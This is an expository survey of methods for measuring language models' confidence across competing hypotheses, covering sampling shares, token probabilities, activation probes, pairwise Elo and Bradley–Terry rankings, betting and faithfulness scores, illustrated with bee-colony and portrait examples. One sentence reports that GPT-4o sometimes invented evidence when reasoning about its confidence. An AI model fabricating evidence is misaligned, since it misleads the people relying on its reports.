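These shares are estimates. With 50 samples, the 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Unlikely hypotheses are harder to estimate, since a cause that the model would name 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing in those samples. The shares also depend on the sampling temperature. A model that chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 will choose them 69% and 31% of the time at 0.5.

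Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. For most mathematics problems, a simple program extracted the final result, and for other questions a second language model reduced each answer to a short standard form. The researchers then grouped matching answers and treated the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if these shares match its accuracy. For example, the largest group should be right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share.

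### Why base models should be semantically calibrated

Pretraining does not explicitly reward a model for accurate shares. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration emerges anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its training penalty.

Suppose that on questions where the largest group has a 70% share, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording in that group by 6/7 and the probability of every other answer by 4/3. The group's share would fall to 60%, and the average logarithmic penalty would fall by

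0.6 ln(6/7) + 0.4 ln(4/3) ≈ 0.023 per question.

Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so such a simple improvement should already be present in a well-trained base model. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would lower its penalty. They did not prove that pretraining makes every such adjustment, which remains an assumption with partial theoretical support.

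The argument also requires that the model can make the adjustment while writing one token at a time. To shift probability away from mites, it needs some indication, before its first word, of how likely it is to blame mites, but it doesn't need the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes by training small add-on networks to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

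The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. This is strong evidence of calibration on questions that resemble the training text, but the theory does not predict it for common misconceptions. The experiments tested only the largest group of answers, so they do not show whether a second-ranked hypothesis with a 30% share is true 30% of the time.

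### How post-training and reasoning change the shares

Post-training tends to break the calibration of base models, usually by making them overconfident. This is consistent with the theory, which covers only models trained with a proper scoring rule.

The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: a base model, one with additional training on example replies, and one with that training followed by direct preference optimisation. The first two were trained with a proper scoring rule throughout and were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to instruction tuning in general, but this comparison points more specifically to preference training.

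Reasoning before answering also violates the theory's conditions, because a model usually can't predict the result of its reasoning in advance. On mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a fairly small share of the samples. If the right answer makes up 60% of the samples on every question, the model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right 100% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems.

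Most current models have been through post-training and reason before they answer, so the theory offers little assurance about them. Their shares can still be useful. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* examined nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Shares based on 100 samples had a calibration error of only 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions.

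Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. The method in this work, BASC, estimates a model's consistency from two answers to each question in a calibration set, without knowing which answers are correct. Suppose 200 first answers had token probabilities of around 90%, and the second answer agreed with the first in 120 cases. The model then has, on average, about a 60% chance of repeating an answer of this kind, so BASC lowers the 90% to 60%. It makes this correction across the whole range of scores by fitting a curve that never falls as the original score rises. Once the curve is fitted, the model answers each new question only once.

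The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset. The learned score in the fourth row replaces token probabilities with a prediction from the model's internal activity.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated number | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| BASC applied to token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.084 | 0.708 |
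| Share of 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| BASC's procedure trained on correct answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

BASC was as well calibrated as 100 samples but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Repeated sampling may therefore still be worth the extra compute for an evaluator who mainly needs to know which answers to distrust.

BASC's mathematical guarantee is about how closely the reported confidence matches the consistency of the model's own answers. If a model blames mites in nine out of ten answers about a type of colony loss that pesticides usually cause, BASC, applied perfectly, will report 90% confidence in mites. How well the reported confidence is calibrated to the truth depends on how well consistency tracks correctness in the subject.

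### Scoring each hypothesis on a list

When the hypotheses are known, the evaluator can read the model's probability for each hypothesis's label and rescale those probabilities to sum to 1. If the labels A, B, C and D have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, rescaling gives 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The remaining 20% belonged to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence, and doesn't measure the probability that all four hypotheses are false.

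*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) used this method for multiple-choice questions after preliminary tests showed it was consistently better calibrated than asking for a number. But a model may prefer a particular letter or position, so it is sensible to repeat the question with the hypotheses reordered and average the results.

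Listing the candidates also prevents vague answers from taking probability from specific ones. A model asked an open question about why the colony died might put much of its probability on "disease" or "stress", which leaves less for mites. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found this effect when a model had to identify a secret word. In free text, generic words such as "secret" competed with the right answer. Scoring the 20 possible words directly improved accuracy for all four models tested, and more than doubled it in the best case.

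Scoring each hypothesis by the probability of its full text penalizes longer texts. Suppose "starvation" has two tokens with a probability of 30% each, and "pesticides from a neighbouring field" has six tokens with a probability of 60% each. The products are 9% and 4.7%, so starvation ranks first. Averaging the probability per token instead gives 30% and 60%, which reverses the order. Part of the length penalty is justified, since a more specific hypothesis is less likely to be true, but a wordier version of the same hypothesis also scores lower. Averaging removes both the justified and the unjustified part, and its results are no longer probabilities of the hypotheses.

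*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tested averaged token scores on 1,323 scientific papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, a model received the background and research question, followed by one of 16 hypotheses. One was the paper's own, and the other 15 were plausible but incorrect. The researchers scored each hypothesis separately, either by the average log probability of its tokens or by the average raw score that the model computes before the softmax.

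The paper's hypothesis came first 33.0% of the time, pooled over seven models and both scores, compared with 16.6% when GPT-5 ranked the full list on request. Random choice would put it first 6.25% of the time. The best result was 53.1%, for Llama 3.2 1B with raw scores, but this was the highest of 14 combinations and the researchers selected it after seeing the results. Raw scores helped some models a great deal and failed for others. They are hard to interpret because adding the same constant to every token's score changes the raw score but not the probabilities.

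A model with one billion parameters is unlikely to be the best judge of research in 12 disciplines. Its success may partly reflect wording, since the real hypotheses could resemble the background text more closely than the alternatives do. The test also measured whether models recognized the hypothesis that scientists had pursued. To test whether models rank hypotheses by truth, an evaluator would need hypotheses that later experiments had confirmed or refuted.

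### Reading confidence from activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes in its internal layers while it processes text. To read confidence from them, an evaluator can collect activations for many answers already marked as right or wrong and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the marks. If *h* is the list of activations for a hypothesis, the probe's estimate is

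1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the training examples. Presenting mites, starvation and pesticides one at a time would give three estimates to compare. Torrielli and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a probe of this type predicted whether answers were correct while the confidence the model wrote down revealed almost nothing.

A probe trained in this way depends partly on the evaluator's labels, and it fails the control test described earlier if the information it uses doesn't affect what the model asserts or does. The learned score in BASC doesn't need such labels because it is trained to predict whether the model will repeat its answer. But it doesn't seem to rely on information found only in the model's own activations. Replacing those activations with a different model's representation of the same question and response lowered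 AUROC only from 0.708 to 0.705. Ashuach and colleagues similarly found that another model's activity usually predicts correctness about as well as the model's own.

Nikas and colleagues looked for a more specific signal, whether the input is ambiguous. They took pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear, and calculated the average difference between their activations at each layer:

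*v* = average of (*h*(ambiguous) − *h*(clear)).

Adding *v* to the activations should make the model treat its input as more ambiguous, and subtracting it should do the opposite. In one example, the input was a multiple-choice question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. The unaltered model identified no ambiguity, but with *v* added, its output included the fact that several people have held the title.

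Changing the activations in this way improved calibration only sometimes, although a training method based on the same directions worked more reliably. Ambiguity is a property of the question, so an evaluator who detects it may learn that the model should be less confident overall, but not whether mites should rank above starvation.

In the secret-word task mentioned above, Torrielli and colleagues used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The target models were trained to give hints about a word without ever writing it. The researchers added the direction of the target's activations to the oracle's own and asked the oracle to name the word. The four oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples.

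When the 20 candidate words were listed, their normalized probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than any other confidence measure. When the oracle wrote its answer freely, the best-calibrated measure was the share of 20 samples that gave the most common answer. The confidence the oracle stated when asked for a number was uninformative. In one pair of samples, it stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while the sample shares were 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

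The results also depended on where the researchers read the activations. For one target model, the oracle's accuracy was 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% with activations from the middle. If an evaluator used an oracle to find out which cause of colony death a model favours, an answer of "mites, 60%" could mean that the model is unsure what killed the bees or that the oracle is unsure which cause the model favours.

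### From pairwise choices to strengths

An evaluator can also ask the language model repeatedly which of two hypotheses is more likely. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from match results, converts these choices into a strength for each hypothesis.

It assumes that odds multiply. If a model prefers H1 to H2 with odds of 4 to 1, and H2 to H3 with odds of 4 to 1, it should prefer H1 to H3 with odds of 16 to 1. To assign the strengths, take one hypothesis as a reference and let *s*ᵢ be the odds of choosing hypothesis *i* over it. The odds of choosing *i* over *j* must then be *s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ, and converting these odds to a probability gives

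P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

Suppose mites (H1) beat starvation (H2) in 8 of 10 comparisons, and starvation beats pesticides (H3) in 8 of 10. An 80% chance of winning is odds of 4 to 1, so *s*₁ = 4*s*₂ and *s*₂ = 4*s*₃. The strengths are therefore in the ratio 16:4:1, and dividing each by their total, 21, gives shares of about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The fit also predicts that mites would beat pesticides 16 times out of 17.

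With more comparisons, there may be no set of strengths that fits the data exactly. The usual solution is to choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which also makes each hypothesis's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If mites beat pesticides in only 7 of 10 further comparisons, the best-fitting shares become 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The fitted model then predicts that mites would beat pesticides in 82% of comparisons, compared with the observed 70%. A large discrepancy like this would mean that no single set of strengths describes the choices well.

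The Elo system, which originated in chess, expresses the same relationship on a different scale. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus an arbitrary constant, so

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

In the original example, mites would have an Elo rating 241 points above starvation and 482 above pesticides. Elo ratings usually change after each match, and change more when the result is surprising. Bradley–Terry instead fits all the results at once.

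### Why strengths need not be probabilities of truth

The shares of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 would be the model's own probabilities if it chose each hypothesis in proportion to how likely it considered it. But a sensible model asked which of two causes is more likely should choose that cause every time. If it considered only mites and starvation, it would choose mites in all ten comparisons whether it gave them a probability of 51% or 99%.

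The Bradley–Terry probability of ten straight wins is [*s*₁/(*s*₁ + *s*₂)]¹⁰. This keeps rising as *s*₁ grows relative to *s*₂, so no finite ratio fits best and the share for mites approaches 100%. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by their research ideas, commits in advance to interpreting only the order when one side wins essentially every comparison.

Software often adds a penalty for extreme values to keep the strengths finite, but the penalty then determines the result. One common penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared logarithms of the strengths. With ten wins out of ten, the share for mites is 89% if λ is 1 and 98% if λ is 0.1, and neither number depends on the model's 51%.

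Unstable answers can cause the opposite error. If a model gives mites 99% but misreads the question and picks starvation in two of ten comparisons, the shares will be 80% and 20%. The win rate therefore measures how consistently the model chooses, which depends on both the difference between its confidence in each hypothesis and the noise in its replies.

### Correct order, wrong distances

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) measured how much information is lost when only wins and losses are recorded in a related setting, where language models judge which of two chatbots gave the better reply. It compared eight judges' ratings of 55 chatbots with ratings based on human votes.

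The judges recovered the order of the chatbots fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but were less accurate about the gaps between their ratings. Their ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge. The judges tended to rate strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low, so predictions of which chatbot would win were overconfident.

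Each judge had graded both replies from 1 to 10 on six criteria, so the researchers knew how close each comparison was. Counting only wins, losses and ties treated a narrow win the same as a decisive one. Kargi and Salinas instead converted the average difference in grades, *d*, into a probability,

1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)),

and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these probabilities. They chose β using human votes, always excluding the chatbot whose rating they were estimating. With β at 0.5, a difference of half a point counts as a 56% win and a difference of four points as an 88% win. The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, while the order hardly changed.

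The same approach would help with the dead colony. If the evaluator asks the model how probable mites are relative to starvation and enters its answer of 51% instead of a win for mites, the fitted strengths will be 51:49. But this brings back a stated number, with its rounding and overconfidence, and correcting those requires known outcomes. Kargi and Salinas could use human votes because they wanted to predict human preferences, but the beekeeper would need cases in which someone had established the cause of death.

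### Comparing confidence across questions

Pairwise choices can also show which of a model's answers to different questions are most reliable. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) describes relative confidence estimation, in which a model receives two questions with its own answers and chooses the one it is more confident it answered correctly. Repeating this with random pairs gives a set of choices that Elo, Bradley–Terry or a similar method converts into a ranking of the questions.

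The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their main measure was the model's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff. On average, relative confidence scored 3.5 percentage points higher than asking directly for a number and 1.7 points higher than combining several sampled answers and stated confidences. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, it scored 0.1 points lower than the sampling method. All five models are now old, and the gains may differ for newer ones.

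The measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when GPT-4o had to judge which question was harder without seeing its own answers. Asking it to reason before choosing didn't help, partly because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

This method compares a model's confidence across questions, rather than across rival hypotheses. The model's answers to two questions can both be right, unlike two different complete explanations of the colony's death. The method could help the beekeeper decide which of the model's diagnoses of two hives to trust more. The final scores are also not calibrated probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled them so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, so the least certain answer in any collection gets a score of 0, even if it is probably correct.

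### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of several AI agents that propose, criticise and improve research ideas. One of these agents ranks competing hypotheses in an Elo tournament, where each new hypothesis starts at 1200 points (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). The agent compares the leading hypotheses through simulated debates with several turns and uses shorter comparisons for the rest.

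The debates focus on novelty, correctness and testability, so the winner may not be the hypothesis the model considers more likely to be true. A well-established explanation of colony deaths could lose to a less probable but more original one. A 200-point lead over another hypothesis predicts winning about 76% of comparisons with it. The tournament always has a leader, even if every hypothesis in it is false.

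Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the ratings track correctness by having Co-Scientist answer questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They sorted its answers into bands of 50 Elo points and calculated the accuracy in each band. Because some bands might contain easier questions than others, they also calculated how often Gemini 2.0, the underlying model, answered the same questions correctly on its own. Higher-rated answers were generally more accurate, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions.

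This is good evidence that the tournament can favour the correct answer when a question has one. It is weaker evidence about open research problems, where novelty can matter as much as correctness. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked candidates for treating leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. But the experiment couldn't show whether higher-rated candidates were more likely to work than lower-rated ones, because experts selected the drugs from the top of the list.

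With a simple prompt, the agent also tended to prefer whichever hypothesis was presented second, and the debate format greatly reduced this bias. A general safeguard is to judge every pair in both orders, as *What Proves You Wrong* does. It accepts a winner only if both orders agree, and separately reports the rest as pairs the judge can't resolve. It also counts the two judgments as one observation, since treating them as independent would make the sample look twice as large as it is.

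### Inferring a ranking from actions

Finally, an evaluator can observe which hypothesis the model acts on. Interpreting an action requires knowing what is at stake. Suppose treating the neighbouring hives for mites saves 9 units of value if mites caused the death and wastes 1 unit if they did not. With a probability *p* that mites are to blame, treatment is worthwhile when

9*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 10%.

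A recommendation to treat therefore shows only that the model gives mites a probability above 10%. It might still give starvation a much higher probability. The evaluator can narrow this range by varying the payoffs. If the model stops recommending treatment once the waste rises to 6 units and the saving falls to 4, its confidence in mites is below 60%.

This calculation works only if the model weighs penalties and rewards correctly. The models described earlier that almost never declined to answer, even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points, would seem far more confident by this method than they said they were. The evaluator can reduce this problem by offering two bets with the same prize, one on mites having killed the colony and one on starvation. The choice then depends only on which cause the model considers more likely, though again it doesn't show how much more likely. To get a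 number, the evaluator can replace the second bet with a lottery that has a known chance of winning. If the model bets on mites when the lottery has a 50% chance but chooses the lottery at 60%, its probability for mites is between 50% and 60%.

A model's choice of next experiment is also behavioural evidence of how it ranks the hypotheses, but it may test a hypothesis it considers unlikely because the test is easy or would rule out a serious danger. The beekeeper's model might suggest checking the honey stores first only because looking into the hive takes a minute and a pesticide analysis takes weeks.

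## Whether these measurements reveal a confidence the model has

Suppose a museum asks a model who painted an unsigned portrait. The candidates are Rembrandt, one of his pupils and a later copyist. The model states a confidence of 70% in the pupil, but it names the pupil in 11 of 20 sampled answers (55%). When the museum asks whether a pupil painted the portrait, the model gives the word "Yes" a probability of 50%. An evaluator can test all three measures for calibration if experts have since identified the painters of enough such portraits. But calling any of these numbers the model's own confidence assumes that the model has such a confidence and that the method measures it.

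Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine both assumptions and defend three claims.

1. Researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean this literally.
2. It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
3. Even if models have credences, the usual techniques may fail to measure them.

The first claim is about what researchers mean by a model's "confidence." They attribute confidence in claims about films or history, which are not claims about tokens, so the word does not seem to be shorthand for the probability of the next token. Keeling and Street reject the reading that it means any useful number a developer can extract, because researchers often say they want honest models, and some worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense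 only if producing good numbers differs from reporting a confidence one has. Still, a curator who only wants accurate attributions can use the numbers without deciding whether the model has credences.

The second claim depends on what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a real state that combines with an agent's desires to cause behaviour. Behaviourists treat it as a summary of the agent's consistent choices. Keeling and Street adopt the mentalist reading for language models, partly because researchers hope that a model's confidence will help explain how it works. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, which is some evidence that models have such states. But a state that correlates with truth need not be a belief, and even a belief might represent statements only as true or false, without degrees of confidence.

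When Kumaran and colleagues later strengthened an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, the model declined fewer questions. This is further evidence that the model has a confidence of its own, because it shows that the signal comes in degrees and affects behaviour, as a credence should on the mentalist view. But the experiment covered only one model and one kind of decision, so it leaves open whether the same signal also ranks rival hypotheses.

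### How each method could fail

A model's stated confidence varies between replies, so a single reply gives only one of the numbers the model might have stated. Keeling and Street accept that many replies might cluster around an underlying credence, as a person's answers might, so their objection is strongest against relying on a single reply. Averaging many replies reduces the randomness but doesn't correct an error that all the replies share, such as writing 95% for almost everything.

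Sampled answers depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature and the cutoff *p* in top-*p* sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds *p*. Suppose the model's probabilities are 55% for "pupil", 30% for "Rembrandt" and 15% for "copyist". If *p* is 0.5, every answer will be "pupil". If *p* is 0.8, about 65% of answers will be "pupil" and 35% "Rembrandt". Keeling and Street suggest setting both *p* and the temperature to 1, which leaves unchanged the distribution the model learned in training.

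Even with these settings, they find no mechanism to ensure the share of samples giving each answer matches the model's credence in it. The theory by Nakkiran and colleagues partly fills this gap by explaining why a base model's shares should match how often its answers are right. But it links the shares to accuracy rather than to credences, and it doesn't cover most post-trained models, which may have learned to give their top answer every time.

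An evaluator needs a rule for converting token probabilities, which belong to words, into credences, which belong to propositions. Suppose the museum asks whether a pupil painted the portrait, and the first word of the model's reply has these probabilities: "Yes" 50%, "Sure" 10%, "No" 15%, "Probably" 12%, "Unsure" 5% and unrelated words 8%. Keeling and Street consider three rules.

- **Simple:** take the probability of "Yes", which is 50%.
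- **Additive:** add its synonyms, which gives 60%.
- **Normalized:** divide that total by the probability of all words meaning yes or no, which gives 60/75, or 80%.

The normalized rule, which resembles P(True), leaves out "Probably" and "Unsure", although these words also express an attitude to the claim. Including them would mean combining the probability of each word with the degree of confidence it conveys, and there is no obvious way to do this. An evaluator can avoid the problem by allowing only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. A harder problem is that "Did a pupil paint this?" and "Is it true that a pupil painted this?" can produce different probabilities. Averaging over many wordings would give a steadier number, but Keeling and Street point out that someone would still have to explain why the average should track a credence.

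For a behaviourist, consistent choices would be enough to show that a model has a confidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets can reveal what a model believes. Bets and proper scoring rules work on people because people want the money. A model can't receive the payment and might not care about it. This doubt now seems weaker for capable models, since Smolin and Wilder could predict those models' decisions fairly well from the probabilities the models stated. The doubt still applies to models that almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty for a mistake.

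Reading a model's activations avoids the randomness of sampling, but a probe may detect a property that only correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose standards for deciding when an internal representation works like a belief.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein designed their standards for judging representations of whether a sentence is true. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and each standard has a counterpart for a ranking of hypotheses.

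| Standard | What it requires of a representation | What it would require of the ranking of painters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | For well-documented portraits, the real painter usually comes first, and the probabilities do well under a proper scoring rule |
| Coherence | It obeys the rules of logic or probability and survives rewording | The three probabilities total at most 1, and "a pupil" gets the same number as "a student" |
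| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | A method that recovers the ranking of painters also recovers a ranking of diagnoses |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing the ranking changes which painter the model names or which test it recommends |

Accuracy is required because beliefs should help explain why models succeed. But accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because many other properties coincide with truth on questions with settled answers. For example, a probe might detect that a claim is easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested a published probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

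Herrmann and Levinstein recommend applying this standard only to questions the model should be able to answer, which avoids ruling out a badly calibrated ranking by definition. If the standard applied to every question, an inaccurate ranking wouldn't count as the model's own. The evaluator can use well-documented portraits to find the ranking and disputed ones to test its calibration.

An evaluator can check whether a model's confidences are coherent without knowing who painted a work. As described earlier, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 sometimes gave confidences that were far from coherent. The check has to use the original numbers, because dividing any set of confidences by their total makes them sum to 1. Coherence is also too weak a test on its own, because what most people believe about a painting can be as coherent as the truth.

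Uniformity matters mainly for practical reasons. Evaluators want to read a model's ranking of hypotheses when nobody knows the answer, and they can do so only if a method developed on known cases still works on unknown ones. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. In work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, the direction in activation space that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative phrasings.

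Of the four standards, use is the most relevant to a ranking's practical effects. Researchers test it by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes as expected. Kumaran and colleagues did this for confidence in an answer. A similar test for the portrait would weaken the signal for the pupil and check whether the model recommended a different laboratory analysis. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect also depends on what the model is trying to do. A false belief about the pupil would impair both a model trying to inform the museum and one trying to deceive it, but in different ways.

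### People's answers also depend on the question

It would be unfair to require models' confidence to be more stable than people's. In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a humorous dialogue on a statistics blog, an audience objects to a speaker's use of the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that the beliefs researchers get from people also depend on the method, and that people's stated beliefs don't necessarily explain their decisions. The dialogue cites no studies, but the finding mentioned earlier, that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives, is an example of this dependence on method. Herrmann and Levinstein note that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent but are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful.

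So a difference between 70% and 55% for the pupil doesn't prove that the model lacks a credence. But large discrepancies matter more for a model than for a person, because the measurements are most of the evidence that a model has beliefs. We have other reasons to think that people do, including a shared biology and long experience of predicting what others will do.

### Faithful calibration

A different approach is to test whether a model's words match its internal confidence, whether or not either matches the truth. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, use a measure that Gal Yona and others had proposed in 2024. It divides a response into *N* claims and compares how decisively the model expresses each claim, dec(*A*ₙ), with the model's internal or "intrinsic" confidence in it, conf(*A*ₙ):

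faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |dec(*A*ₙ) − conf(*A*ₙ)|.

Suppose a model writes, "The portrait is Dutch. A pupil of Rembrandt possibly painted it." A judge rates the decisiveness of the first sentence at 1 and of the second at 0.4. The evaluator then samples 20 more answers. Nineteen agree that the portrait is Dutch and one contradicts this, so the intrinsic confidence in the first claim is 0.95. Eleven agree that a pupil painted it and nine contradict this, so the intrinsic confidence in the second is 0.55. (An answer that neither supports nor contradicts a claim would count as half.) The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05 and 0.15, which average 0.10, so the faithfulness is 0.90. If the model left out "possibly" and the judge rated the second sentence at 1, the second gap would rise to 0.45 and the faithfulness would fall to 0.75.

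This calculation doesn't depend on who painted the portrait, whereas factual calibration compares expressed confidence with the truth. A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. The table gives an invented example of each combination, based on a hundred attributions.

| | Accurate: right as often as stated | Inaccurate: right less often than stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | States 90%, repeats its answer in 90% of samples, is right 90% of the time | States 90%, repeats its answer in 90% of samples, is right 50% of the time |
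| **Unfaithful** | States 60%, repeats its answer in 90% of samples, is right 60% of the time | States 90%, repeats its answer in 60% of samples, is right 60% of the time |

Yona and colleagues call the errors in the top right cell "honest mistakes." The bottom left case could arise if a developer trained an overconfident model to state corrected numbers. Those numbers would help a museum, but they would be a poor guide to how consistently the model will name the same painter.

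### What MetaFaith found

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the claims and rated their decisiveness, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67. A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average faithfulness just by always sounding confident. To prevent this, the researchers calculated faithfulness separately for ten ranges of intrinsic confidence and averaged the results to get a score called cMFG.

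Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average cMFG scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. A model that always sounded completely certain would score about 0.5, because its faithfulness at each level of confidence would equal that confidence, and the average over all levels is one half. Even with the best of several simple prompts chosen for each dataset, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

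GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote system prompts that described the tested model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, these prompts raised the score from 0.57 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.60 to about 0.73 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human evaluators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time.

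However, a model could score about 0.75 by expressing every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. So the score alone can't show whether a model hedges the right claims or just hedges more. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging examples, GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.68 to 0.69, so much of its gain may have come from hedging more.

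A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence would reveal uniform hedging. With the simpler prompts, Liu and colleagues compared each model's average decisiveness and confidence across datasets, and the correlation was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

Improving factual calibration may not help. Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method that has a model recall facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Temperature scaling had mixed effects, sometimes raising cMFG.

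### Interpreting hedges on the model's own terms

MetaFaith rates decisiveness by human standards, which may be unfair. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was 90%, it would mislead most readers, but someone who knew this pattern could interpret it correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used hedges consistently across 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

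The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. Within a dataset, different hedges also had similar average confidences, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of the mean.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable. For 11 of the 13 models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Leaving it out reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. With most of these models, a museum could assume that "a pupil painted it" expresses more confidence than "perhaps a pupil painted it", but should not infer much from the difference between "perhaps" and "probably".

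A MetaFaith-style prompt made the hedges even harder to tell apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, their relative spread fell from 29% to 13%. This fits the suspicion that such prompts make models hedge more without making them much more selective about when they hedge.

### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long traces in which they often express doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five datasets that included mathematics, science and law. It compared the decisiveness of individual steps with three estimates of intrinsic confidence. The first combined hidden states with token probabilities, and the second used token probabilities alone. For the third, ten new continuations were sampled from the same point in the trace, and the estimate was the share that agreed with the step.

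The table gives average scores for two of the models. The researchers adapted cMFG to cover only the range of confidence each model used, so these scores aren't comparable with those in MetaFaith.

| Model | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by the first two estimates, and QwQ-32B by the third. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from sampling.

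Scaling an estimate differently can also change the faithfulness score, even when the model's words and probabilities stay the same, because the score depends on the distance between two numbers. The raw estimate from token probabilities has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. A raw value of 6 becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would have made it 0.60.

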